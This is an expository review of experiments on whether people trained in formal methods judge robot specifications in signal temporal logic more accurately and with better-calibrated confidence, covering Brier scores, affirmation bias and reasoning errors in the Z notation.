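# Does expertise in formal methods improve calibration when people validate AI behavior?

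## Validating AI behavior against a specification, and measuring calibration

Formal methods use mathematical logic to describe and check systems. Engineers have long applied them to hardware and software, and researchers now apply them to robots and other autonomous systems, including some that learn their behavior from data. The work centers on a specification, which is a precise statement in logic of which behaviors a system is allowed. Software can often prove that a system satisfies its specification, but a person has to judge whether the specification describes the right behavior. It seems natural to give that job to someone trained in formal methods, on the assumption that they will judge more accurately and know when to be unsure.

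Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification, or the behavior it allows, is what people want. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, take the distinction from the IEEE's software standard, under which validation means checking whether a product "solves the right problems". System modelers define validation somewhat differently, and some people doubt that the two are separate activities. The distinction is worth keeping for autonomous systems, because proving that a system meets the wrong requirement doesn't make it safe. Hurley and colleagues cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who holds that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements rather than mistakes in implementing them.

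Supporters of using formal specifications for validation as well as verification argue that the specifications are readable. Every symbol has a fixed meaning, and anyone who knows the notation can translate a formula into English, whereas the millions of numbers inside a neural network have no such translation. Hurley and colleagues observe that supporters almost never state the further assumption that a person who can read each part of a short formula will understand what the whole formula permits. A small example shows how large that assumption is.

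### What a formula permits

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a logic for stating what must hold always, or at some moment, within a time interval. A signal is any quantity that changes over time, such as a robot's distance from a wall. The simplest STL statement compares a signal with a threshold ("distance ≥ 2"), and time operators then say when the comparison has to hold. Smith and Leahy (2026), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, define the two operators that matter most here:

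- G[a,b] φ, "always": φ holds at every moment from a to b.
- F[a,b] φ, "eventually": φ holds at one or more moments from a to b.

G works like a long chain of ANDs across the time steps, and F like a long chain of ORs. (Some authors draw G as a box and F as a diamond, as in *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (2026).)

Now take a robot on a grid. It must reach a goal square within 30 steps, and guards who stand still will catch it if it comes within one square of them. The rules are those of a game that Hurley and colleagues built for their experiments. Suppose the specification reads, in full:

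F[0,30](at goal)

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) defines a specification as valid if and only if every plan that satisfies it wins. The formula in this example is invalid because it contains nothing about guards. One plan that satisfies it takes the robot on a wide loop around the guards, reaches the goal at step 22 and wins. Another plan also satisfies it but cuts straight across the grid and passes right beside a guard at step 9, so it loses even though it reaches the goal square at step 14.

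An engineer could repair it by adding a second clause:

F[0,30](at goal) AND G[0,30](distance to nearest guard ≥ 2)

This rules out the losing plan, but it is slightly stricter than the game, because the robot must now keep clear of the guards until step 30 even if it reaches the goal at step 22 and the game ends. A third STL operator, "until", would fit the rules more closely by requiring the robot to keep its distance only until it reaches the goal. Small mismatches like these, where a formula is looser or stricter than intended, are common in validation.

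STL can also measure the margin by which a plan satisfies or violates a formula, which Smith and Leahy call robustness. For "distance ≥ 2", robustness is the distance minus 2. For G, it is the minimum of those margins over the interval, and for F, it is the maximum. If the distances to the nearest guard over four steps are 4, 3, 1 and 2, the margins are 2, 1, −1 and 0. The robustness of "always at distance 2 or more" is therefore −1, and the plan violates the formula because of the third step alone.

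A reader can understand all of this and still approve the faulty specification. F and G range over the moments within one plan, while validity requires that every permitted plan wins. Someone might see F[0,30](at goal), picture the wide loop around the guards, confirm that it satisfies the formula and wins, and answer "valid". They have read the notation correctly but shown only that *some* permitted plan wins. Siu and colleagues suggest that a shortcut of this kind may explain many of the errors in their experiment with human reviewers.

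Showing that a specification is valid also takes much more work than showing that it is invalid. One permitted plan that loses is enough to show that it is invalid, but a few winning plans are not enough to show that it is valid. If the robot can stay put or move in one of four directions at each step, 30 steps allow 5^30 sequences of moves, or about 9 × 10^20, which is too many to check one by one. A reviewer has to reason about the whole set, usually by trying hard to construct a plan that obeys the formula and loses. A specification can also contain clauses that contradict each other, in which case "every permitted plan wins" is true only because no plan is permitted. Siu and colleagues counted such specifications as invalid and gave participants a separate answer for them.

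Validation matters more when software builds the robot's behavior directly from the formula, a process called synthesis and the subject of Smith and Leahy's paper. A planning program given F[0,30](at goal) will return a plan that satisfies the formula, with a proof if needed, but the formula doesn't require the plan to avoid the guards.

A computer could also check the robot game, because "reach the goal and stay clear of the guards" can be written as a formula and compared with the specification. That would be verification, which needs no human. Hurley and colleagues concede this, but they used the game because they could not score the reviewers without a win condition that a machine can check. People have to validate AI behavior because real intentions, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists", are hard to write as formulas, so there are seldom correct answers to score against. Experiments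 on validation therefore use a simple, codified intent as a stand-in. Hurley and colleagues argue that if people struggle with an intent as simple as winning a game, they are likely to do worse with harder ones. That is plausible, but an expert's knowledge of a real domain might make up some of the loss.

### Scoring answers and scoring confidence

The first thing to measure is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. The false acceptance rate, the share of invalid items that a reviewer approves, is also needed because accuracy depends on the mix of cases. A reviewer who approves everything is right 50% of the time when half of the specifications are invalid, and 90% of the time when a tenth of them are, but the false acceptance rate is 100% in both cases.

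Accuracy is measured over many answers, but a person relying on a reviewer usually has only one and wants to know how far to trust it. The reviewer's stated confidence might help. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. *Underweighting Alternatives and Overconfidence* (McKenzie, 1997) defines a well-calibrated person as one who is correct X% of the time when reporting X% confidence. Overconfidence is average confidence minus average accuracy, when the difference is positive. It is common, and in the experiments McKenzie reviews, people who report 90% confidence are typically right between 70% and 80% of the time.

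Resolution is how much a person's confidence differs between right and wrong answers. It is separate from calibration, though the two are easy to confuse. A reviewer can be perfectly calibrated and have no resolution.

Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 specifications and get 65 right. Reviewer A reports 65% confidence every time, so A is perfectly calibrated and, on calibration alone, the better reviewer. Reviewer B reports 90% confidence on 50 cases and gets 40 right (80%), then reports 60% on the other 50 and gets 25 right (50%). B is overconfident by 10 points at both levels, and therefore overall.

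Yet B is more useful. Suppose a colleague has time to recheck only 50 of the 100 answers. A's confidence doesn't help the colleague choose which ones, so the unchecked 50 will contain 17 or 18 errors on average. With B, the colleague can recheck the "60%" answers, which leaves 10 errors in the unchecked half.

A measure that captures both sides of this comparison comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed scoring a forecaster by the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. (Forecasters use "verification" for checking forecasts against the weather, which is not the engineers' sense.) In the form now usual for yes-or-no events, the Brier score is

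Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a reviewer's confidence the "event" is that the answer was right. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so its values run from 0 to 2 and come out twice as large.

The score has a property that Brier was after from the start, which is that bluffing does not pay. If a reviewer is right with probability p and states confidence f, the expected score is

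p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

and this is lowest when f equals p. A reviewer who is right 65% of the time and says so each time scores 0.2275. Claiming certainty every time would cost 0.35.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Group the answers by the confidence the reviewer stated. For each level k, let n_k be the number of answers, P_k the stated confidence and h_k the share that were right. Let N be the total number of answers and h the overall share right. Then

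Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = sum over k of (n_k/N)(h_k − P_k)²
- resolution = sum over k of (n_k/N)(h_k − h)²
- uncertainty = h(1 − h)

Despite its name, a high reliability term means poor calibration. Resolution is subtracted because it improves the score. It grows when high-confidence answers turn out right more often than the rest. For reviewer B, reliability is ½(0.8 − 0.9)² + ½(0.5 − 0.6)² = 0.010, and resolution is ½(0.8 − 0.65)² + ½(0.5 − 0.65)² = 0.0225.

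| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | B after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Average confidence | 65% | 75% | 65% |
| Reliability term | 0 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Resolution term | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Uncertainty term | 0.2275 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |
| Brier score | 0.2275 | 0.215 | 0.205 |

B scores better than A despite being overconfident, because only B's confidence helps distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The last column shows B's score when someone who has B's record reads every "90%" as 80% and every "60%" as 50%. Zhu and Ebert, two specialists in forecast evaluation, point out that a statistical correction can always repair reliability afterward but cannot add resolution. The correction depends on two things that validation work doesn't guarantee: a record of which earlier answers turned out to be correct, and B continuing to behave in the same way.

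Studies should report the components of the Brier score as well as the total, because the total alone can mislead. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe a person who answers 60% of a set of questions correctly and reports 90% confidence on every right answer and 80% on every wrong one. By the formulas above, that person's Brier score is 0.262, worse than the 0.24 they would earn by reporting 60% confidence on every question. Yet anyone who noticed the pattern could use the person's confidence to separate the right answers from the wrong ones without error.

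Accuracy also has to appear beside the score, because the uncertainty term depends only on how often the reviewer is right, and above 50% it shrinks as accuracy rises. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time and says "80%" every time scores 0.16, much better than B, despite having no resolution. So if experts get better Brier scores than novices, they may be answering more questions correctly without being any better at telling which of their answers are right.

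Measures of resolution have a related weakness. Fleming and Lau point out that the same person will seem better at telling right answers from wrong ones on an easy task than on a hard one, and a task that is hard for a novice may be easy for an expert. One remedy is to compare a person's confidence ratings with those an ideal observer could give at the same level of performance. A score of 0.7 then means that 30% of the evidence available for the decision was not reflected in the confidence rating. This only partly solves the problem; Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on six large datasets, found that many depend strongly on task performance, and judged none of them perfect. The measures also need a lot of data. When Rahnev deliberately corrupted 2% of the confidence ratings, scores based on 50 answers fell by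 about a third of their normal random variation, while scores based on 400 fell by about the full amount of it. Siu and colleagues collected 30 answers per participant, and Hurley and colleagues collected ten. With so few answers per person, researchers can compare groups but can learn little about any one reviewer.

The scale used to record confidence also limits what a study can measure. Siu and colleagues asked for confidence on a five-point scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident". Fleming and Lau note that a rating of 4 means little outside its experiment, while a stated probability of 0.7 can be compared with how often the person is right. Researchers can still use verbal ratings to measure resolution, which is whether people are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. But measuring overconfidence in the strict sense, as the number of percentage points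 by which confidence exceeds accuracy, requires confidence stated as a percentage. When a study reports overconfidence from a verbal scale, the finding depends on a judgment about what "very confident" ought to mean.

### Who counts as an expert

Studies measure expertise in at least three ways, and their results are not interchangeable.

The easiest way to measure expertise is to ask people how familiar they are with the subject. Siu and colleagues did this on a five-point scale, but some participants mistook everyday arithmetic for formal logic. The researchers read participants' written explanations and adjusted some scores, only ever downward, so that everyone left in the expert group had a fair claim to expertise. Hurley and colleagues did the same and ended with only seven people who rated themselves above 3 out of 5.

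Self-ratings of expertise have a deeper problem in research on confidence because they are themselves expressions of confidence. People who tend to give high ratings will probably claim more familiarity and also report more certainty on each answer, so the two will correlate regardless of what people know. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* (Double, 2025) reports a related problem. Volunteers did a visual task and a reasoning test, rating their confidence as they went, and about four weeks later filled in a questionnaire on how well they monitor their own performance. On many of the measures, those who claimed to be good at monitoring themselves tended to be worse at it. High self-ratings went with higher confidence and lower scores on the tasks. The result does not carry over directly to technical knowledge, where people may have firmer grounds for a self-rating,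 such as a degree or a job, but it is reason enough to want a better measure.

Years of experience are harder to inflate. The computer scientist Rick Vinter used this measure in studies of people trained in Z, another specification language. He also recorded coursework, which Siu and colleagues contrast with years of experience. But years of experience measure exposure rather than what a person learned from it. Someone may write specifications for a decade and rarely have to judge whether somebody else's is valid, or find out whether that judgment was right.

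The third measure is tested skill, a score on problems with known answers. It is the most direct of the three, provided the test covers the right skill. The reader who approved F[0,30](at goal) after picturing one winning plan would pass a quiz on what F and G mean. A test of validation problems would expose that reader's mistake, but its problems must be separate from those used to measure accuracy. Otherwise, skilled people would be more accurate by definition. Siu and colleagues gave participants practice questions before the main task, but grouped people as "familiar" or "not familiar" based on self-ratings.

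Whichever measure a study uses, asking whether expertise "improves calibration" combines two questions. One is whether expertise raises accuracy. The other is whether it makes confidence more informative, so that an expert's doubts fall mainly on the wrong answers. Expertise could do the first without the second, partly because of how people come to feel sure of anything. If training raised reviewer A's score from 65 right answers to 80 but A still reported the same confidence on every case, A's approvals would deserve more trust than before, but anyone relying on them still couldn't tell which 20 to check.

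## Experiments in which people check robot specifications

Two experiments at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defense research center, come closest to showing whether people who know formal methods judge specifications more accurately, and whether they are more confident when they are right. In both, participants read a specification for a robot in a simple game, judged whether every plan it permitted would win, and rated their confidence. Siu and colleagues tested 62 people in 2023, with poor results. In 2024, Hurley and colleagues gave a similar task to 55 people, some of whom used a teaching method meant to help. Both samples included more members of the public than people who knew formal methods.

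### Claims of interpretability

Siu and colleagues began by checking how researchers support the claim that formal specifications are interpretable. They searched a research database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic, the family of logics that includes STL, along with interpretability or a similar word. Of the 38 papers they found, 25 made the claim. Three of the 25 cited social science to support it, but none of the three built the cited ideas into its method. No one other than a paper's own authors tried to interpret the specifications in any of the 25.

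The formulas in this literature can be hard to read. Siu and colleagues quote one as a simple case, from work by Aasi and colleagues on learning specifications from data. It translates roughly as follows: either z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491 and v stays at or above 3.31 from 473 to 490, or z does not stay below 1.69 throughout and y drops below 10.54 at some moment from 473 to 491. Each clause is easy to translate, but it is much harder to tell which behaviors the whole formula allows.

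Members of the same laboratory later ran a far larger search for papers on explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers and could confirm a test with human participants in 128 of them, or 0.7%. That figure is probably too low, because the team read only the 253 papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" and missed any study that described its participants in other words. They answer that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%, but they also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which had tested with users. The true share is uncertain, but most researchers who claim explainability evidently don't test it with people. Of the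 128 papers that did, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many asked participants little more than whether they found the system explainable.

### The 2023 experiment

Siu and colleagues recruited from a pool of volunteers at MIT and emailed formal-methods research groups other than their own. Participants learned the rules of a grid-based game of capture the flag, read an explanation of STL and worked through practice questions with feedback. Each then judged 30 specifications, drawn at random from a set of 60. The blue robots had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red ones, which appeared in only some of the scenarios and never moved. Participants chose among three answers:

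- The specification is valid.
- It is invalid because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid because a plan can satisfy it and still lose.

Participants earned $5 plus $0.67 for each correct answer, and the top scorer earned another $25. Payment did not depend on the confidence ratings, so participants had no financial reason to rate their confidence carefully.

On average, people got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Hosea Siu described this to MIT News (2023) as "quite terrible". A person guessing at random among the three answers would get 33%, so the participants had learned something. But half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have averaged 50%, more than the typical participant scored.

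Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score somewhat higher. The rank correlation between self-rated familiarity and score was 0.279 (p = 0.019, so a correlation this strong would occur about 2% of the time if there were no real relationship). Of two participants picked at random, the one more familiar with formal methods would have the higher score roughly six times in ten. With only 62 participants, the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.03, which is next to nothing, to about 0.49, which would be a substantial advantage.

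A regression that also included age, education and the features of each specification gave a lower p-value for familiarity (< 0.001). The correlation is safer to rely on, because the regression used 1,860 individual answers and Siu and colleagues describe no adjustment for each person having supplied 30 of them. Without one, a trait such as familiarity looks like a more certain predictor than it is. Education, for example, was significant in the regression (p = 0.014) but not in a rank correlation across the 62 people (p = 0.079).

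Notation does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees, and the format made no significant difference to accuracy, though they tended to prefer the English, which several found closer to natural language. Reading the symbols is the most obvious skill that experts have over novices. If translating them into English doesn't help, the hard part is probably working out what the formula permits, and a degree in logic may or may not give much practice at that.

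Length and depth of nesting did not significantly predict errors either, although the data showed a slight trend in the expected direction. The specifications were all short, at 17 to 49 symbols, so the experiment had little chance of showing an effect of complexity. Siu told MIT News that they were no more than a paragraph of text, much shorter than anything in a real system.

### Affirmation bias

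People judged valid specifications correctly more often than not, but they were usually wrong about specifications that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues express these gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. It was 0.82 for valid specifications and −1.12 for those that allowed a loss, and by convention anything beyond 0.8 in either direction is large. They conclude that people tend to call a specification valid whether or not it is, which they name affirmation bias. They suggest that this may happen because people find negative information slower and more tiring to process, and because they take the shortcut of stopping at the first winning plan.

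Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which counted an answer of "invalid" as correct only when the reason was also correct. A participant with no preference for approving, who flipped a coin to choose between "valid" and "invalid" and flipped again to choose the reason for "invalid", would get 50% of the valid specifications right but only 25% of the invalid ones. Someone guessing at random among the three answers would also get about two-thirds of the losing specifications wrong, so being wrong more often than right does not by itself prove bias.

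People probably did lean toward approval, since they got more than half of the valid specifications right but did badly on the others. The size of that lean is unclear because the effect sizes don't give the false acceptance rate, which here is the share of losing specifications that people called valid. Some of the wrong answers may instead have been "no plan can satisfy it".

The experiment gave no clear sign that knowing formal methods makes people less ready to approve a specification. Siu and colleagues compared the 13 people who rated their familiarity with formal methods at 4 or 5 with the 49 who rated it lower, and found no significant difference in how often the two groups gave each answer. The difference closest to significance was in how often they answered "no plan can satisfy it" (p = 0.025, against a threshold of 0.017 adjusted for three tests). With only 13 people in the more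 familiar group, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

### The 2024 experiment

Hurley and colleagues tried to get people to explore what a specification permits before judging it. They used active learning, a teaching approach in which students do something with the material instead of only taking it in. They had good reason to expect it to help, because a 2014 review of 225 studies had found that active learning improved results in science and engineering courses.

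The game was the one from the earlier example, in which a robot must reach a goal and avoid the guards. Each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. A control group only gave answers. Two other groups also had to draw paths on the map. Before answering "valid", they had to draw three paths that obeyed the specification and won the game, and before answering "invalid", they had to draw one that obeyed it and lost. Software checked every path one of these groups drew and rejected those that broke the specification. The other group got no feedback.

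Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The control group averaged 62%, the group that drew without feedback 66%, and the group that drew with feedback 67%. These differences were not significant, even though drawing roughly doubled the time people spent, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. But the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. After Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had given up, each group had 13 to 15 members, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 16 points or more. The team also notes that much of the strong evidence for active learning comes from courses lasting a semester or more, whereas their participants had one session.

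The paths that participants drew are more informative than their scores. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths violated the specification they were supposed to satisfy. People who answered correctly were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied the specification when it was valid, but less likely when it was invalid. Many who approved an invalid specification had evidently understood it well enough to draw winning paths that satisfied it. Some who rejected one supported their answer with a losing path that the specification did not allow, so scoring only the answers would count them as correct despite their faulty reasoning.

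The exercise may even have encouraged the error it was meant to prevent. Participants had to draw three winning paths before answering "valid", which pushes people to collect confirming examples rather than look for a losing plan. Hurley and colleagues suspect that drawing paths focused participants on a small part of what the specification allowed. One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and looking for any way it could get itself caught.

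Software could do some of that searching. Hurley and colleagues suggest generating plans that only just satisfy the specification, the ones with the lowest robustness, and showing them to the reviewer as possible edge cases. Siu and colleagues had proposed displaying example plans next to the formula, or asking people which of several specifications is valid so that they can't just say yes to the one they are shown. Neither team tested its ideas.

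Affirmation bias did not clearly recur in 2024. People had only two answers to choose from, and whether a specification was valid did not significantly predict whether they judged it correctly. The three-answer format may have exaggerated the bias a year earlier, but the smaller amount of data or the drawing task could also explain the difference.

Familiarity with formal methods did not predict accuracy either. This null result is weak evidence, because only seven people rated their familiarity above 3 out of 5, and the average rating was 2. If the true correlation was 0.279, as in 2023, the experiment had slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting it with about 45 people in the analysis.

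The scores were also very noisy. If everyone had the same 65% chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would give the scores a standard deviation of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 10), or about 15 percentage points, which is what Hurley and colleagues observed. Luck matters a little less because some questions were harder than others, but the scores still showed hardly any difference in skill that familiarity could explain. In 2023, luck would have produced a standard deviation of about 9 points, but the actual figure was 20, so those participants really did differ. Most of that difference was unrelated to how familiar they said they were with formal methods.

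### Why 45% and 65% are not comparable

The designs of the two experiments differ too much to conclude from the 20-point increase that people improved, for example because of better instruction.

| | 2023 experiment | 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 55 |
| Specifications judged by each person | 30 | 10 |
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Accuracy from blind guessing | 33% | 50% |
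| Symbols per specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| Format | Formula, English text or decision tree | Formula with operators written as words |
| Participants with familiarity above 3 out of 5 | 13 | 7 |
| Mean accuracy | 45% | 65% |

The number of answer options matters most. A common correction for guessing measures how far people got from the guessing rate toward a perfect score. The result is (45 − 33) / (100 − 33), or about 18%, for 2023 and (65 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 30%, for 2024. This correction reduces the gap between the two years from 20 points to about 12. It is rough because it assumes that people who don't know the answer choose evenly among the options, which people with an affirmation bias don't do.

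The samples also differ. Hurley and colleagues excluded people who had given up, while the 2023 average includes everyone who finished. The 2024 specifications were longer, which should have made them harder, but the game had only one robot, which had to reach a single goal and did not have to carry a flag home. It is not known how much each of these differences affected the results. In both studies, people performed better than blind guessing but, as Hurley and colleagues say of their own result, far below what most real uses would require.

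### Confidence in right and wrong answers

Looking back on the 2023 data, Hurley and colleagues write that formal-methods expertise raises confidence substantially, raises accuracy only slightly and "decouples accuracy from confidence", but the evidence is weaker than this wording implies. If they are right, a confident approval from an expert would be less reliable than the same approval from a novice, which would be a serious problem for anyone who relies on experts.

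Siu and colleagues separately averaged each participant's confidence ratings for right and wrong answers. Among the 49 people unfamiliar with formal methods, confidence was slightly higher when they were right (p = 0.002, d = 0.123). Among the 13 who were familiar with them, confidence was very high in both cases, and the difference was not significant. A non-significant result in 13 people does not show that no difference exists, so these results do not establish that confidence was less closely related to correctness among the experts than among the novices.

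The published numbers are enough to work out what a test on 13 people could have found. The test takes the average gap between a person's confidence when right and when wrong, divides it by how much that gap varies from person to person, and multiplies by the square root of the number of people. For 49 people, p = 0.002 corresponds to a result of about 3.3. Dividing by √49 gives a gap of 0.47 standard deviations. If the experts' gap was equally large, the expected result for 13 of them is

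0.47 × √13 ≈ 1.7

and a test on 13 people needs 2.18 to reach significance. It would get there about one time in three. To raise the odds to four in five, the team would have needed about 38 experts. Even if the 13 had shown no gap whatsoever, the 95% confidence interval would have extended to 0.6 in either direction, which easily includes the 0.47 found in the other group.

A more direct test of the claim would compare the gap among experts with the gap among novices. Siu and colleagues only tested each group separately. Two groups that hardly differ can still produce one significant and one non-significant result, especially when one group is almost four times as large as the other.

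The novices' confidence was also close to useless as a guide to whether their answers were correct. The printed effect size of 0.123 is much smaller than 0.47 because it compares the gap between confidence when right and when wrong with the spread of confidence between people, which was far wider. The two figures imply that a person's average confidence when right and when wrong correlated at above 0.95, so the ratings mostly reflected who was confident and very little about which answers were correct. If people's averages had a standard deviation of one point on the five-point scale, the novices' gap would be about an eighth of a point. Siu and colleagues call the difference across the whole sample "operationally negligible". Expertise could not have done much to decouple confidence from accuracy, because the two were barely connected among people without it.

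The confidence scale also makes it harder to detect a difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, because a person who chooses 5 for most answers cannot show greater confidence in the right ones. Its points are verbal labels, so it can measure resolution but not calibration in the strict sense. Siu and colleagues describe their participants as overconfident, particularly those who knew formal methods. That is a reasonable description of people who reported very high confidence but, as MIT News put it, did only slightly better than novices. However, it relies on verbal confidence ratings and self-rated expertise, which may both reflect a habit of giving high ratings.

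Resolution was poor again in 2024, as confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers in any of the three groups. The group that drew paths without feedback came closest to a significant difference (p = 0.040, against a corrected threshold of 0.016), and Hurley and colleagues call the method promising for that reason. The result is weak grounds for optimism, given that the same group submitted so many paths that broke the rules.

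In the 2024 data, people with more experience in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) were more confident, and the correlation was stronger for wrong answers (0.530) than for right ones (0.320). This hints that resolution may get worse as experience grows, which would happen if experience raised confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones. However, a correlation measures how closely experience and confidence move together, not how steeply confidence rises with experience. With about 45 people, the confidence intervals overlap widely, at roughly 0.28 to 0.71 for wrong answers and 0.03 to 0.56 for right ones.

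Hurley and colleagues take a more favorable view, writing that better performance justifies the extra confidence. Their evidence is also weak. STEM experience correlated with accuracy at 0.599 in the control group, but that group had 13 people, the correlation did not meet the corrected significance threshold, and STEM background was not a significant predictor in the full sample.

### What the experts were experts in

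Formal-methods researchers seldom validate specifications by hand. Siu and colleagues point out that these researchers often work at a higher level, for example by using specifications to learn a system's properties, and that current training includes little practice in manual checking. The team also invented the validation scenarios for the experiment, so it treats every participant as new to the task. People who are good at breaking rules may be better suited to the task than people who are good at writing them. Siu and colleagues mention auditors, quality assurance staff and lawyers, and Hurley and colleagues add compliance officers and forensic accountants. Neither team recruited such people as a comparison group.

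The experiments therefore test whether general familiarity with formal logic helps people make an unfamiliar kind of judgment after a short introduction. They provide much less evidence about engineers who have spent years validating specifications for one type of system and have learned which ones later failed, because the participants had no such feedback.

Reviewers at work also face different stakes and have different expectations from the participants. Participants lost 67 cents whether they approved a bad specification or rejected a good one, but at work the first mistake might cause an accident and the second a delay. Reviewers will also usually have some idea of how often specifications are faulty, which the participants did not. Siu and colleagues leave open how such expectations would interact with affirmation bias. A reviewer who has seen fifty good specifications in a row might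 well approve the next one more readily, but fear of blame could have the opposite effect. For these reasons, the team declines to estimate from its results how people perform in real robot validation.

### Later studies

As of early December 2026, no research group appears to have published a direct replication of either experiment. The claim that prompted them is still being made. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (November 2026) describes temporal logics as a "compact and interpretable language", but warns that writing down intended behavior in them is error-prone, particularly for non-experts. The paper is about software that works out a specification by questioning a person, which machine-learning researchers call active learning (unrelated to the teaching method of the same name). Usually, the software proposes a formula, asks whether it is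 equivalent to what the person wants, and expects a counterexample if it is not. The paper objects that users may lack the formal expertise to answer. The Lincoln Laboratory participants had the same difficulty, but many of the experts among them seem to have had it too.

The closest later experiment involves ordinary code. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with a postcondition, a logical statement that should hold whenever the function has finished. A language model had written the postconditions, and half of them were wrong. Participants accepted 74% of the correct ones but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. They did not have to pick a reason for rejecting a statement, so the scoring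 problem that makes the 2023 result hard to interpret cannot explain this gap.

Accuracy on the correct and faulty versions differed most for a function that returned the items two lists had in common, sorted and without repeats. The faulty postcondition failed to remove repeats, so it would have rejected some correct results. Only 10% of the people who saw it noticed the fault, while 92% of those who saw the correct version approved it. Participants who wrongly accepted a faulty postcondition took 97 seconds on average, and those who caught the fault took 123. In follow-up think-aloud sessions with ten other programmers, people looked for counterexamples mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had.

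Confidence also varied little in this experiment. It averaged between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, regardless of whether the postcondition was correct or whether the programmer judged it correctly. The programmers were not selected for knowing formal methods, which makes it less likely that formal training causes uninformative confidence. Kaufman and colleagues also found no evidence that programming experience, Python skill or practice at writing postconditions predicted accuracy.

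Faulty specifications in the robot games were usually too loose and let a losing plan through, but the faulty postconditions in this study were too strict and rejected a correct result. A postcondition that was only too loose counted as correct, and participants rated its completeness separately. Those ratings are the closest equivalent to spotting a specification that permits too much. They correlated only weakly (0.18) with the share of bugs that each postcondition could catch.

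## Experiments on how trained readers reason in formal notation

The robot experiments included few people who knew formal methods and gave them an unfamiliar task. Other researchers have tested people on notations they had already learned, which is a fairer test of whether training helps. In most of these tests, participants work out what a formula means or implies but don't compare it with a separate intention, so the results don't measure validation directly. They are still relevant because someone who is wrong about what a specification implies will also be wrong about what it permits.

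### Inference in Z

Z is a formal notation that uses set theory and logic to describe a system's state and the operations that change it. In *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot report four experiments with 120 people who knew Z: 72 academic staff, 26 students and 22 computing professionals. They had used Z for an average of 4.6 years, and 110 of them had studied formal logic. They worked without time pressure, so haste is unlikely to explain their mistakes.

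One experiment tested 40 people on rules of the form "if p then q". A reader given such a rule and one further fact may draw one of four conclusions, only two of which are valid.

| Further fact | Tempting conclusion | Name | Does it follow? | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | q | Modus ponens | Yes | 98% |
| not q | not p | Modus tollens | Yes | 83% |
| not p | not q | Denying the antecedent | No | 85% |
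| q | p | Affirming the consequent | No | 73% |

Vinter and colleagues print the last two percentages the other way round. They probably swapped the labels, because they also write that people had the most difficulty with affirming the consequent, and their regression shows the same.

One of their questions concerns a program that monitors a nuclear reactor. The specification contains this rule:

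coolertemp > Maxtemp ⇒ ¬(reactor_status! = Ok)

In English, the rule is that if the cooler temperature is above the maximum, the program reports a status other than "OK". Participants learned that the status was not "OK" and had to choose what they could conclude about the temperature: that it was above the maximum, that it was at or below the maximum, that it was above the minimum, or nothing. The correct answer is "nothing", because the rule covers only what happens when the temperature is too high. The program might also report a problem at a normal temperature, for example because a pump had failed. On the hardest versions of this kind of question, up to 45% of participants drew the invalid conclusion, which in this example is that the temperature was above the maximum.

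The mistake is to read a one-way rule as a two-way rule. An engineer who makes it will believe that the program reports a problem *only* when the temperature is too high, and will wrongly conclude that the specification rules out false alarms. The engineer may then approve the specification because it seems stricter than it is.

In everyday life the same inference is often a sensible guess, since an abnormal status makes overheating more likely. Loomes and Vinter (1996), in *Formal methods*, concluded from preliminary experiments that people often reason about formal specifications in this probabilistic way instead of following the logic. Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1997), in *Quantified reasoning in formal specification*, report that computing scientists trained in Z also carried over everyday errors when they reasoned about "all" and "some".

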